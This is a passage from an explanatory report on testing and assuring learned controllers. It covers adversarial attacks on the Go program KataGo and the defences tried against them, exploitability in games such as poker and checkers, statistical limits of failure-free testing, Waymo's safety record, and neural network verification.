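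The gift attack relies on *superko*, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo lets the attacker capture two of its stones and then needs to take one stone back, but superko forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker sets this up beside one of its own groups that should be dead, and uses its next move to make that group safe.

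*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. Its gifts at moves 344 and 366 each brought a dead group back to life, and it lost by 10.5 points. The mistake is strange because the network's input marks the moves that superko forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even without the rule. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge these positions too, so the weakness had probably existed for some time.

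A second attacker, trained further from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, still used rings. It beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker had gone from winning 91% of games to losing all 200, and the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained a third attacker, which builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The attacker's new training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's network. The attacker was still improving when the researchers stopped.

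### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence tries to use up the possible attacks by repeating the cycle. The researchers began with the 2022 network that had lost to the original attacker. They trained it on 82% self-play and 18% games against the attacker, then froze it and retrained the attacker to beat it. They did this nine times.

In each round the network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It could also still beat earlier attackers, so the two sides were not cycling through the same strategies. But the ninth attacker, which the network had never practised against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

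Every attacker in the series used a ring, but the rings differed in size and place, and in the shape of the stones inside them. The last attacker tended to use a small diamond of four stones. A person would see these as minor variations that call for the same defence. The network seems to have learned a defence against each version without learning the general rule.

The researchers also trained two attackers that had no contact with the intermediate networks, since a real attacker would probably have none. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that these attackers won 81% and 91.5% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The low win rates at 4,096 visits are a gain for the defence, because the original attack carried over easily to much deeper search. The gain may not last, because progress in such training is hard to predict. The original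 attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked at high visit counts.

The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114. Blocking known attacks therefore takes little compute compared with finding new ones, so defenders would benefit from faster ways of finding attacks. Samvelyan notes that the KataGo attack depends on compute-intensive tree search, whereas his own search for difficult starting positions needs no training. However, finding such a position doesn't show that an opponent could bring it about in a real game.

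The defence also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final network lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from.

### A different type of network

The programs known to lose to ring attacks all appear to use convolutional networks. KataGo's developer suggested that such networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is alive, which fails for large groups. To test this, the researchers trained a transformer by self-play, without any games from KataGo.

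The resulting program was strong. *Vision transformer*, also on the project's website, reports that, at 65,536 visits, the program beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and split two games with the 4-dan Ryan Li. It lost to Li in a complicated corner pattern that had troubled earlier programs, and won the rematch after he agreed to avoid that pattern.

Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. A convolutional network trained the same way for comparison was also highly vulnerable to the retrained attacker, so the attack does not depend on the type of network. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and grew as the networks became stronger.

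This is good evidence that convolution is not the cause, although the transformer had only 16 layers and a much deeper one might do better. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against opponents that judge groups the same way it does may never face moves that expose errors in that judgment.

KataGo switched to transformers in the summer of 2026, and there appears to be no published test of whether ring or gift attacks beat these networks. The result for the 2024 transformer may not apply to them, because they are stronger and KataGo's training includes positions from past attacks. But that result gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will remove the weakness.

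### What the defences achieved

The table shows how the new attackers performed. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, and any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the network.

| Network attacked | Attack | Network's visits per move | Won by the attacker | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
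| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's high figure mostly reflects how little training it had. The retraining alone used about 73% as much computation as the transformer.

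The defences made attacks harder. The original attacker had won 82% of games even when KataGo used a million visits per move, and no new attacker did as well against the defended versions of KataGo at 65,536 visits. The attacks were also harder for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier programs by hand, could make the gift attack work only when KataGo did not search. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with one kind of ring. But with the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, and also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

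Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets even a weak version of this standard, because amateurs would find the right reply to these attacks almost every time.

### Games whose worst case is known

In some games, researchers can prove that a program is unbeatable instead of waiting for the next attacker to test it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. The team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until enough lines of play reached that database to prove the draw. They didn't need to examine every position, because proving that a player can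 always draw only requires finding one good move in each position that player can reach and checking every reply to it. A program that follows the proof can't lose, so its exploitability is zero.

Poker needs a different method because players can't see each other's cards and must sometimes bluff at random. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) starts with any strategy and records, for each decision, how much better each alternative would have done. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors picks rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 1 and 2. The player then picks paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. After each round, the player adds the new regrets to the old ones and adjusts these proportions to match. The strategy keeps changing, but when both players use this method, their average strategies approach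 an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by switching to another strategy.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues, also at Alberta, used a version of CFR on two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They then calculated the best possible reply to their strategy across the whole game. An opponent playing that reply would win about 0.001 big blinds per hand on average, or about a cent if the big blind, a compulsory bet, is $10.

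That is too little for a person to detect in a lifetime. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, the standard error of their lifetime average would be 5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.0006. To be 95% confident of having an advantage, the player would need to have won an average of about 0.00105 big blinds per hand, slightly more than even a perfect opponent would expect to win.

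No-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, is too large for this calculation. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Bowling tested several leading no-limit programs with a simple attacker that looks only at its next bet and assumes that both sides will then check or call to the end. Some of the programs lost money to it faster than a player who folds every hand would. The same attacker lost to DeepStack, a program that recalculates an approximate equilibrium as it plays. This is encouraging, but a better attacker might still beat DeepStack.

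### Why Go allows only lower bounds

Go is too large for anyone to calculate the best possible reply to a program, so researchers use a trained attacker as an *approximate best response*. For any attacker σ,

exploitability(π) ≥ v* − v(π, σ)

because the best possible opponent does at least as well as σ. An upper bound would require showing that no attacker does better, which no amount of failed attacks can do.

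On the 0-to-1 scale used earlier for OpenAI Five, v* is 0.5. KataGo's 2022 network won 3% of its games against the original attacker at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 0.47. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the third attacker gives a lower bound of only 0.06. The ninth attacker in the repeated cycle gives no positive lower bound, because it lost more games than it won.

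These numbers are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't measure progress. A perfect player would presumably beat all these programs nearly every time, so their true exploitability is close to the maximum of 0.5. A slightly stronger ordinary program that won 56% of games would also give a bound of 0.06. The attackers are worrying because they take little compute to train and win with strategies that an amateur could defeat.

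Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given win rate. This measurement also gives only an upper bound, since someone may later find an attack that needs less. They also ask how quickly a program overcomes an attack as the program searches more. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of themselves that used a fixed amount of search. A program that could readily correct its own mistakes would not need this extra search.

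Small boards are an exception. KataGo's developer considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, though without a rigorous proof. The attackers won some games at this size, but by ordinary play. The gift attack and the ninth attacker's rings worked only on boards 11 by 11 or larger, and one of the separately trained attackers needed 15 by 15. Near-perfect play removes the weakness, but programs cannot achieve it on a full board.

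### Training against a population

If self-play fails because the opponents are too alike, developers can train the program against a more varied group. AlphaStar's league did this with exploiters. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced a more systematic method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), in 2017.

1. Every policy in the population plays every other, and the program records the average scores in a table.
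2. It treats the table as a small game and calculates an equilibrium, which is a mixture of the existing policies.
3. It trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and starts again.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a population that contains only "always rock" is "always paper". With both in the population, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best reply to that is "always scissors". With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no reply beats it. The exploitability of the equilibrium mixture is 1 with one policy, still 1 with two, and 0 with three, because the guarantee holds only when the population contains every strategy that matters.

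No one knows how many such strategies exist in Go, and finding each one takes a lot of compute. An attacker in the nine-round experiment took 568 GPU-days on average, so 100 of them would take more compute than training the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues think methods like PSRO might find the ring attack automatically and train it away, but they did not test this.

Some evidence comes from simpler games. Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave reported in 2022 that when a policy had been trained against a population of opponents, a new attacker had to train for longer before it could beat that policy. Larger populations gave more protection, but the policies could still be beaten.

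### Equilibrium methods in larger games

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the main approaches. AlphaZero-style search works very well in games where nothing is hidden, but it can't minimise exploitability in games like poker. Methods designed to minimise exploitability typically don't scale to games with complicated sets of actions or many players. Two programs have narrowed this gap.

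DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of the opponent's pieces. According to Tseng and colleagues, Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. To stop self-play from cycling, DeepNash's training adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy, then repeats the process with the resulting policy as the new reference. DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked online games against strong human players. That shows good average play against those players, but nobody can calculate its exploitability in the full game.

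*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with its observations, often up to a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It builds a small game from these, calculates an approximate equilibrium with a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), extends the most relevant lines and repeats until its time runs out. It then chooses at random among at most three moves, which makes it less predictable.

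The search would find an exact equilibrium if it had unlimited time and kept the whole game. In practice it has only seconds, and to keep the calculation manageable it leaves out positions that each player knows are impossible and knows the other has ruled out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that some of these positions could matter to the decision, so the method is not always sound in theory. It also uses the latest strategy from CFR, although the convergence proof covers only the average strategy.

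Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program and beat strong human players, including the top-ranked one. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that it is stronger than any other current player, human or artificial. The results support this well for the opponents it faced. But KataGo had a similar record before anyone trained an attacker against it, and Obscuro lost 133 games to the earlier program.

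Direct measurements are less favourable to these specialised methods. In a large 2025 comparison, Max Rudolph and colleagues calculated exact exploitability in five games with hidden information. Over thousands of training runs, methods based on populations or on CFR did no better than general algorithms such as PPO, which trained OpenAI Five. The 2024 paper on FightLadder, a platform for training agents on fighting games, also reported that without human knowledge it was hard to train an agent that exploiters could not beat.

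An equilibrium also protects a player only in the game for which it was calculated. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an attacker to disable some of a poker program's legal actions. One program, which used a learning method meant to approach an equilibrium, roughly broke even in Leduc poker before the attack and lost about 1.6 chips per hand during it. An opponent in ordinary poker can't disable actions, so the result doesn't measure exploitability. But a robot with a jammed motor would lose some of its actions in much the same way.

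## How much can testing show about rare failures?

A failed attack is poor evidence of how often a policy fails, because the attacker may have been weak. Random testing puts an upper limit on the failure rate if the test situations resemble those the policy will face in use. But halving that limit takes about twice as many trials, so demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of testing.

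### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, testers usually look for the value that makes such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A run of n trials without a failure therefore bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The probability that a particular policy is below the limit also depends on what the testers knew about it beforehand.

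HIL-SERL's robots succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on most tasks, which puts an upper limit of about 3% on their failure rate for each of those tasks. They assembled the IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, for which the exact formula gives a limit of 26%. One failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours comes from a rule that such failures should not be expected in the life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights in total, each lasting about 90 minutes. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

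Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy continuously would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years.

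They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

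The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This helps with slow systems, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. The tester must also check whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it. Even if a system received only one input a minute and was tested at 1,000 times its normal speed, finding the last fault in the same program would take 42 years.

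RL developers can run many simulators at once, but even this much testing can't rule out very rare failures. OpenAI Five played for about 45,000 years, or roughly 400 million hours. If a finished controller ran that long without a failure, the result would support an upper limit on its failure rate of about one in 130 million hours, and only in the simulator.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that developers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that they have met them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the earlier work grew out of requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours.

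Prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed. Without it, someone who starts by considering every failure rate equally plausible and then sees n hours without a failure should put the chance of another m failure-free hours at n/(n + m). That is 50% for another n hours, the figure Bloomfield and Rushby use, and 9% for another 10n hours.

Suppose engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults. After n hours without a dangerous failure, the chance of another 10n hours without one is at least 96%, however often a faulty version would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby use such reasoning to argue that 10,000 hours of testing can support the first 100,000 hours of use, and that experience from the first year can then support the next.

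However, the test raised the engineers' confidence only from 95% to 96%. Engineers usually have less reason to be that confident in learned components before testing, so a test without failures justifies much less confidence in a neural network policy than in a well-understood autopilot.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Driving has a less demanding benchmark than aviation because people crash fairly often. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat these rates.

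| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals that of human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

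The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. The last row assumes an 80% chance that the test detects the difference. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before selling cars. Their argument is convincing for deaths, but large fleets can now cover the distances in the injury column. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that their RAND report cited neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had worked on the same problem in aerospace more than 20 years earlier.

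### What the calculations assume

The formulas assume a fixed system. If developers retrain a policy after 10,000 clean trials, those trials tested the old policy, and the new one could have faults that the old one didn't. A system that keeps learning during use may improve, but its earlier test results may also become less relevant.

The trials must also come from the same distribution as the situations the system will face in use. Having no failures in a simulator with dry floors puts no limit on the failure rate in a warehouse with wet ones, as the density-ratio bound showed.

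The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an agent plays 100,000 episodes without a failure, but on only 100 different levels. If failures depend on the level, the relevant number of trials is 100, and the limit is 3% of levels instead of 0.003% of episodes.

Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion calls these ideal conditions "invariance of everything" but still defends the calculations. If the developer has too little evidence to support a safety claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic under real ones.

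### Intervals for the landmark results

When a test does include failures, a *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates compatible with the result. Swift, the racing drone, won 15 of 25 races, so the 95% interval for its true chance of winning runs from 39% to 79%. If the true chance were 39%, Swift would win 15 or more races only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 79%, Swift would win 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

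| Record | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Swift: 15 wins in 25 races | 60% | 39% to 79% |
| QT-Opt: 28 recorded failures in 714 grasps | 3.9% | 2.6% to 5.6% |
| OpenAI Five: 42 losses in 7,257 Arena games | 0.58% | 0.4% to 0.8% |

Swift's record is consistent with it being either clearly worse or clearly better than the champions. It lost eight of 25 races through collisions, and that rate is equally uncertain, with an interval from about 15% to just over 50%. Estimating its win rate to within five percentage points would take about 370 races.

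Five's interval is much narrower, but it applies only to the mix of teams that played over those four days. It also depends on counting every abandoned game as a win. Without those games, Five lost 42 of 4,117, and the interval is 0.7% to 1.4%, which barely overlaps the first one. The way abandoned games are counted therefore affects the estimated loss rate about as much as chance does.

Neither interval applies to a team that knows how to win, because the calculation assumes the system is equally likely to lose every game. For the team that won ten in a row, the chance of winning a game was evidently far above 0.8%.

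If such teams played a tenth of future games and won 90% of those games, Five's overall loss rate would rise to about 9.5%, with no change to its weights. Another million games against the original mix of teams would narrow the interval but would not make it more relevant to these opponents.

### Learning where a policy fails

Testers can find failures faster by concentrating on difficult situations, but they first have to identify them. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The final policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures that training had already produced when the agent was weaker.

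To search for a failure, their program draws many random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted chance of failure and runs the agent from there. If the agent doesn't fail, the program repeats this with a new set.

They tried it on the simulated humanoids described earlier and on a simulated car. The car failed if it hit a wall, and its starting condition was the shape of the track. For the typical car agent, random testing took about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while the search using the predictor took five. Across the five agents trained for each task, the median speed-up was 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Random testing took 77 hours to find a typical humanoid's fall, while the search using the predictor took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

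The search uses the predictor only to rank situations by danger, so the predicted failure rates don't have to be accurate. The ranking is useful only if the final agent fails in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. Training could remove all the early kinds of failure and leave a new one that is absent from the predictor's training data. A simpler search by Uesato and colleagues illustrates the risk. It replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, and one of the five humanoid agents handled all of them but still fell from other poses.

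### Importance weighting

A test full of difficult situations exaggerates the failure rate. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by multiplying each result by its situation's frequency in use divided by that situation's frequency in the test.

Suppose 1% of the items in a warehouse are soft toys and the rest are boxes. A robot fails to grasp the toys 10% of the time and never fails on the boxes. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so a random test of 1,000 items would include about one failure, and often none. A tester who suspects that toys cause the failures could instead test 500 toys and 500 boxes.

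| Item | Share in use | Share in the test | Weight | Failures in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft toy | 1% | 50% | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | 50 |
| Box | 99% | 50% | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is (50 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98)/1,000 = 0.1%, which is correct. This estimate is far more precise than one from a random test, because a count of 50 failures varies proportionally much less than a count of one. Random testing would need about 55,000 attempts to be as precise.

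But the estimate can be badly wrong if the tester has overlooked something. One failed box would count as much as 99 failed toys and raise the estimate to 0.3%. Testing 500 boxes without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.6% on boxes, six times the overall estimate.

Uesato and colleagues used the same correction, and used the predictor to set how often they tested each starting condition. They needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, for their estimate to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate accurately requires covering every important kind of failure.

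The method also helps developers choose between policies. In a long random test of 50 humanoid agents, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. The agent chosen using the weighted test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using the random test.

### Stress tests for aircraft and cars

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. A second program controls the chance events in a simulator, such as the other aircraft's movements. It earns a reward for bringing the aircraft dangerously close together, and the logarithm of the probability of each event it chooses is added to that reward.

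Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program ranks more likely accidents above less likely ones. Three events with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001, so they rank above a single event with a probability of 0.0001 that causes the same accident. This gives engineers a plausible accident to study, but it doesn't give them a failure rate, because there may be many other routes to failure.

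Accelerated driving tests can estimate the rate of rare failures. In 2016 Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan used records of real drivers to model how cars cut in front of each other. They made dangerous cut-ins far more common in simulation, then used importance weights to correct the results for this change. They estimated that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

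In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used RL to teach simulated traffic when to make dangerous manoeuvres. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and they tried the method with a real car on a test track, surrounded by virtual traffic. If the same speed-up held for every kind of fatal crash, RAND's 11 billion miles would fall to between 110,000 and 11 million.

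These results hold only for crashes that the traffic model can produce, and only if the model gives those crashes roughly the right probabilities. Zhao's model covered cars cutting in, so it provided no evidence about pedestrians. If the assumed frequency of a manoeuvre is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate of crashes it causes will be wrong by about the same factor, however many miles the program simulates.

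Searches for failures in game-playing agents often ignore how likely each situation is. Samvelyan's search for weaknesses in the football agent TiZero makes small changes to the worst starting positions found so far, looking for worse ones. The results don't show how often TiZero would lose in ordinary matches, because nobody has specified how often those positions occur.

### When a search finds nothing

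If testers search hard and find no failures, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have found one. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that a policy has a serious weakness, and the search finds such weaknesses 80% of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a weakness is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 1/6

or about 17%. If the search finds only 10% of weaknesses, the chance is still 47%. Testers can measure the detection rate by trying the search on policies with known weaknesses, but the weaknesses people already know about are probably the easier ones to find.

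A search that finds no failures also can't improve on the rule of three unless testers trust their judgment of which situations are difficult. If the robot had grasped all 500 toys and all 500 boxes, the strict limit on its failure rate in use would have been about 0.6%, because its rare failures could all be among the boxes. A random test of 1,000 items with no failures gives a limit of 0.3%. Concentrating on some situations always means testing others less, so the large speed-ups apply to finding and measuring failures, not to proving that there are none.

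### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides the largest public record of an autonomous system working among people. Its driver combines cameras, radar and laser sensors with detailed maps and several learned components, and remote staff can provide guidance in ambiguous situations. Because the record covers this whole system, it doesn't show how reliable RL would be by itself.

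Waymo's latest analysis, published in September 2026, covers its driverless miles through June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the distance as 271.3 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

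The injury rate implies about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles. Chance can't explain so large a gap from the human benchmark. The benchmark is less certain, because people don't report every crash. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo's researchers started from police reports and adjusted for vehicle type, road type and area.

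The same article describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The study covered a wider range of crashes than Waymo's analysis, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but independent support for a large reduction makes Waymo's claim much more credible.

The total number of crashes is a poor guide by comparison. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the total in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported there so far in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

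There is much less evidence on deaths. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appears to have been the Waymo's fault. Two happened before the end of June 2026. One was a pile-up in San Francisco caused by a human driver, which Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates to January 2025. The other killed a motorcyclist in Arizona. Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give an interval of about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate of 1.09 deaths. This comparison is rough because the human figure covers all roads and vehicles and counts deaths instead of fatal crashes.

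None of the crashes appears to have been the Waymo's fault, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 at-fault crashes per 100 million miles. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will expect self-driving cars to be at least 100 times safer than people. Showing this for deaths would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. At the current 50 million miles a quarter, driving that far would take nearly 140 years.

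The usual assumptions are also only partly true here. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures don't cover country lanes or unmapped towns. Waymo has also changed its software many times since September 2020, when the record begins. If the current version had driven only the latest quarter's 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate would be 6 per 100 million miles. Most of the record also comes from Jaguar cars, while Waymo is now moving its driving system to new vehicles with different sensors.

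## Can a learned controller be proved safe or kept within limits?

Unlike random testing, a mathematical proof can show that a policy never fails within a stated set of situations, because it covers all of them at once. But the proof applies to a model, a set of equations that describe the controller and its surroundings, so it protects people only as far as the real robot behaves like the model.

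Researchers have four main ways to guarantee, or nearly guarantee, that a learned controller is safe. They can analyse the network, find a certificate that the robot never reaches an unsafe state, add a shield that blocks dangerous actions, or train the policy under a limit on its expected cost.

### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall. Its controller receives the distance x to the wall, between 0 and 1 metre, and outputs a speed y in metres per second. The network has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

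h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

We want to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.8. *Interval bound propagation* passes the whole range of distances through the network, whereas testing x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on would leave the distances in between unchecked. If x lies between 0 and 1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the speed is at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single distance produces both. The verifier, the program that searches for the proof, can tighten the bound by splitting the range and bounding each part separately, a method called *branch and bound*.

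| Distance x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The speed never exceeds 0.75 in any part, which proves the claim. The best current verifiers need fewer splits because they pass formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. For example, above half a metre, both neurons receive positive inputs and pass them on unchanged, so the speed is x − (x − 0.5), or exactly 0.5. If a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier either encloses its output between two straight lines or splits the problem into a case for each sign. In the worst case, 300 such neurons produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so a verifier has to rule out most of them together.

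### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The test uses 45 neural networks trained to imitate a table of advice that the designers computed from a simplified model of two aircraft. Each network takes five inputs describing the encounter and scores five pieces of advice, such as turning left. One property to check is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published the first such checks, proving some properties and finding inputs that violated others.

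*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 each program had 116 seconds per problem. Across all 24 sets of problems in the main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

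The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million weights, close to OpenAI Five's 159 million. But the problems for that network cover only small changes to particular images, a far smaller set than everything a robot might see. The largest network that controls a vehicle appears to be one for taxiing aircraft, with about 203,000 weights, including those in the part that generates its camera images. The problems that cover every state of a control task use networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and states described by two to six numbers.

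Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The organisers usually discover a false proof only when another program finds a counterexample, so they may miss some. A long-term goal is to require each program to output a proof that others can check. Many verifiers also prove results for exact arithmetic, but real networks compute with rounded numbers, so an output proved to be just within a limit may exceed it on the robot's computer.

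### From one decision to a whole journey

The proof about the toy controller shows that its speed stays within a limit, but not that the robot avoids the wall. To prove that, a verifier has to combine the network with a model of how the robot moves, which is called *closed-loop verification*. The verifier starts with a range of possible states, calculates a range that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from the new range.

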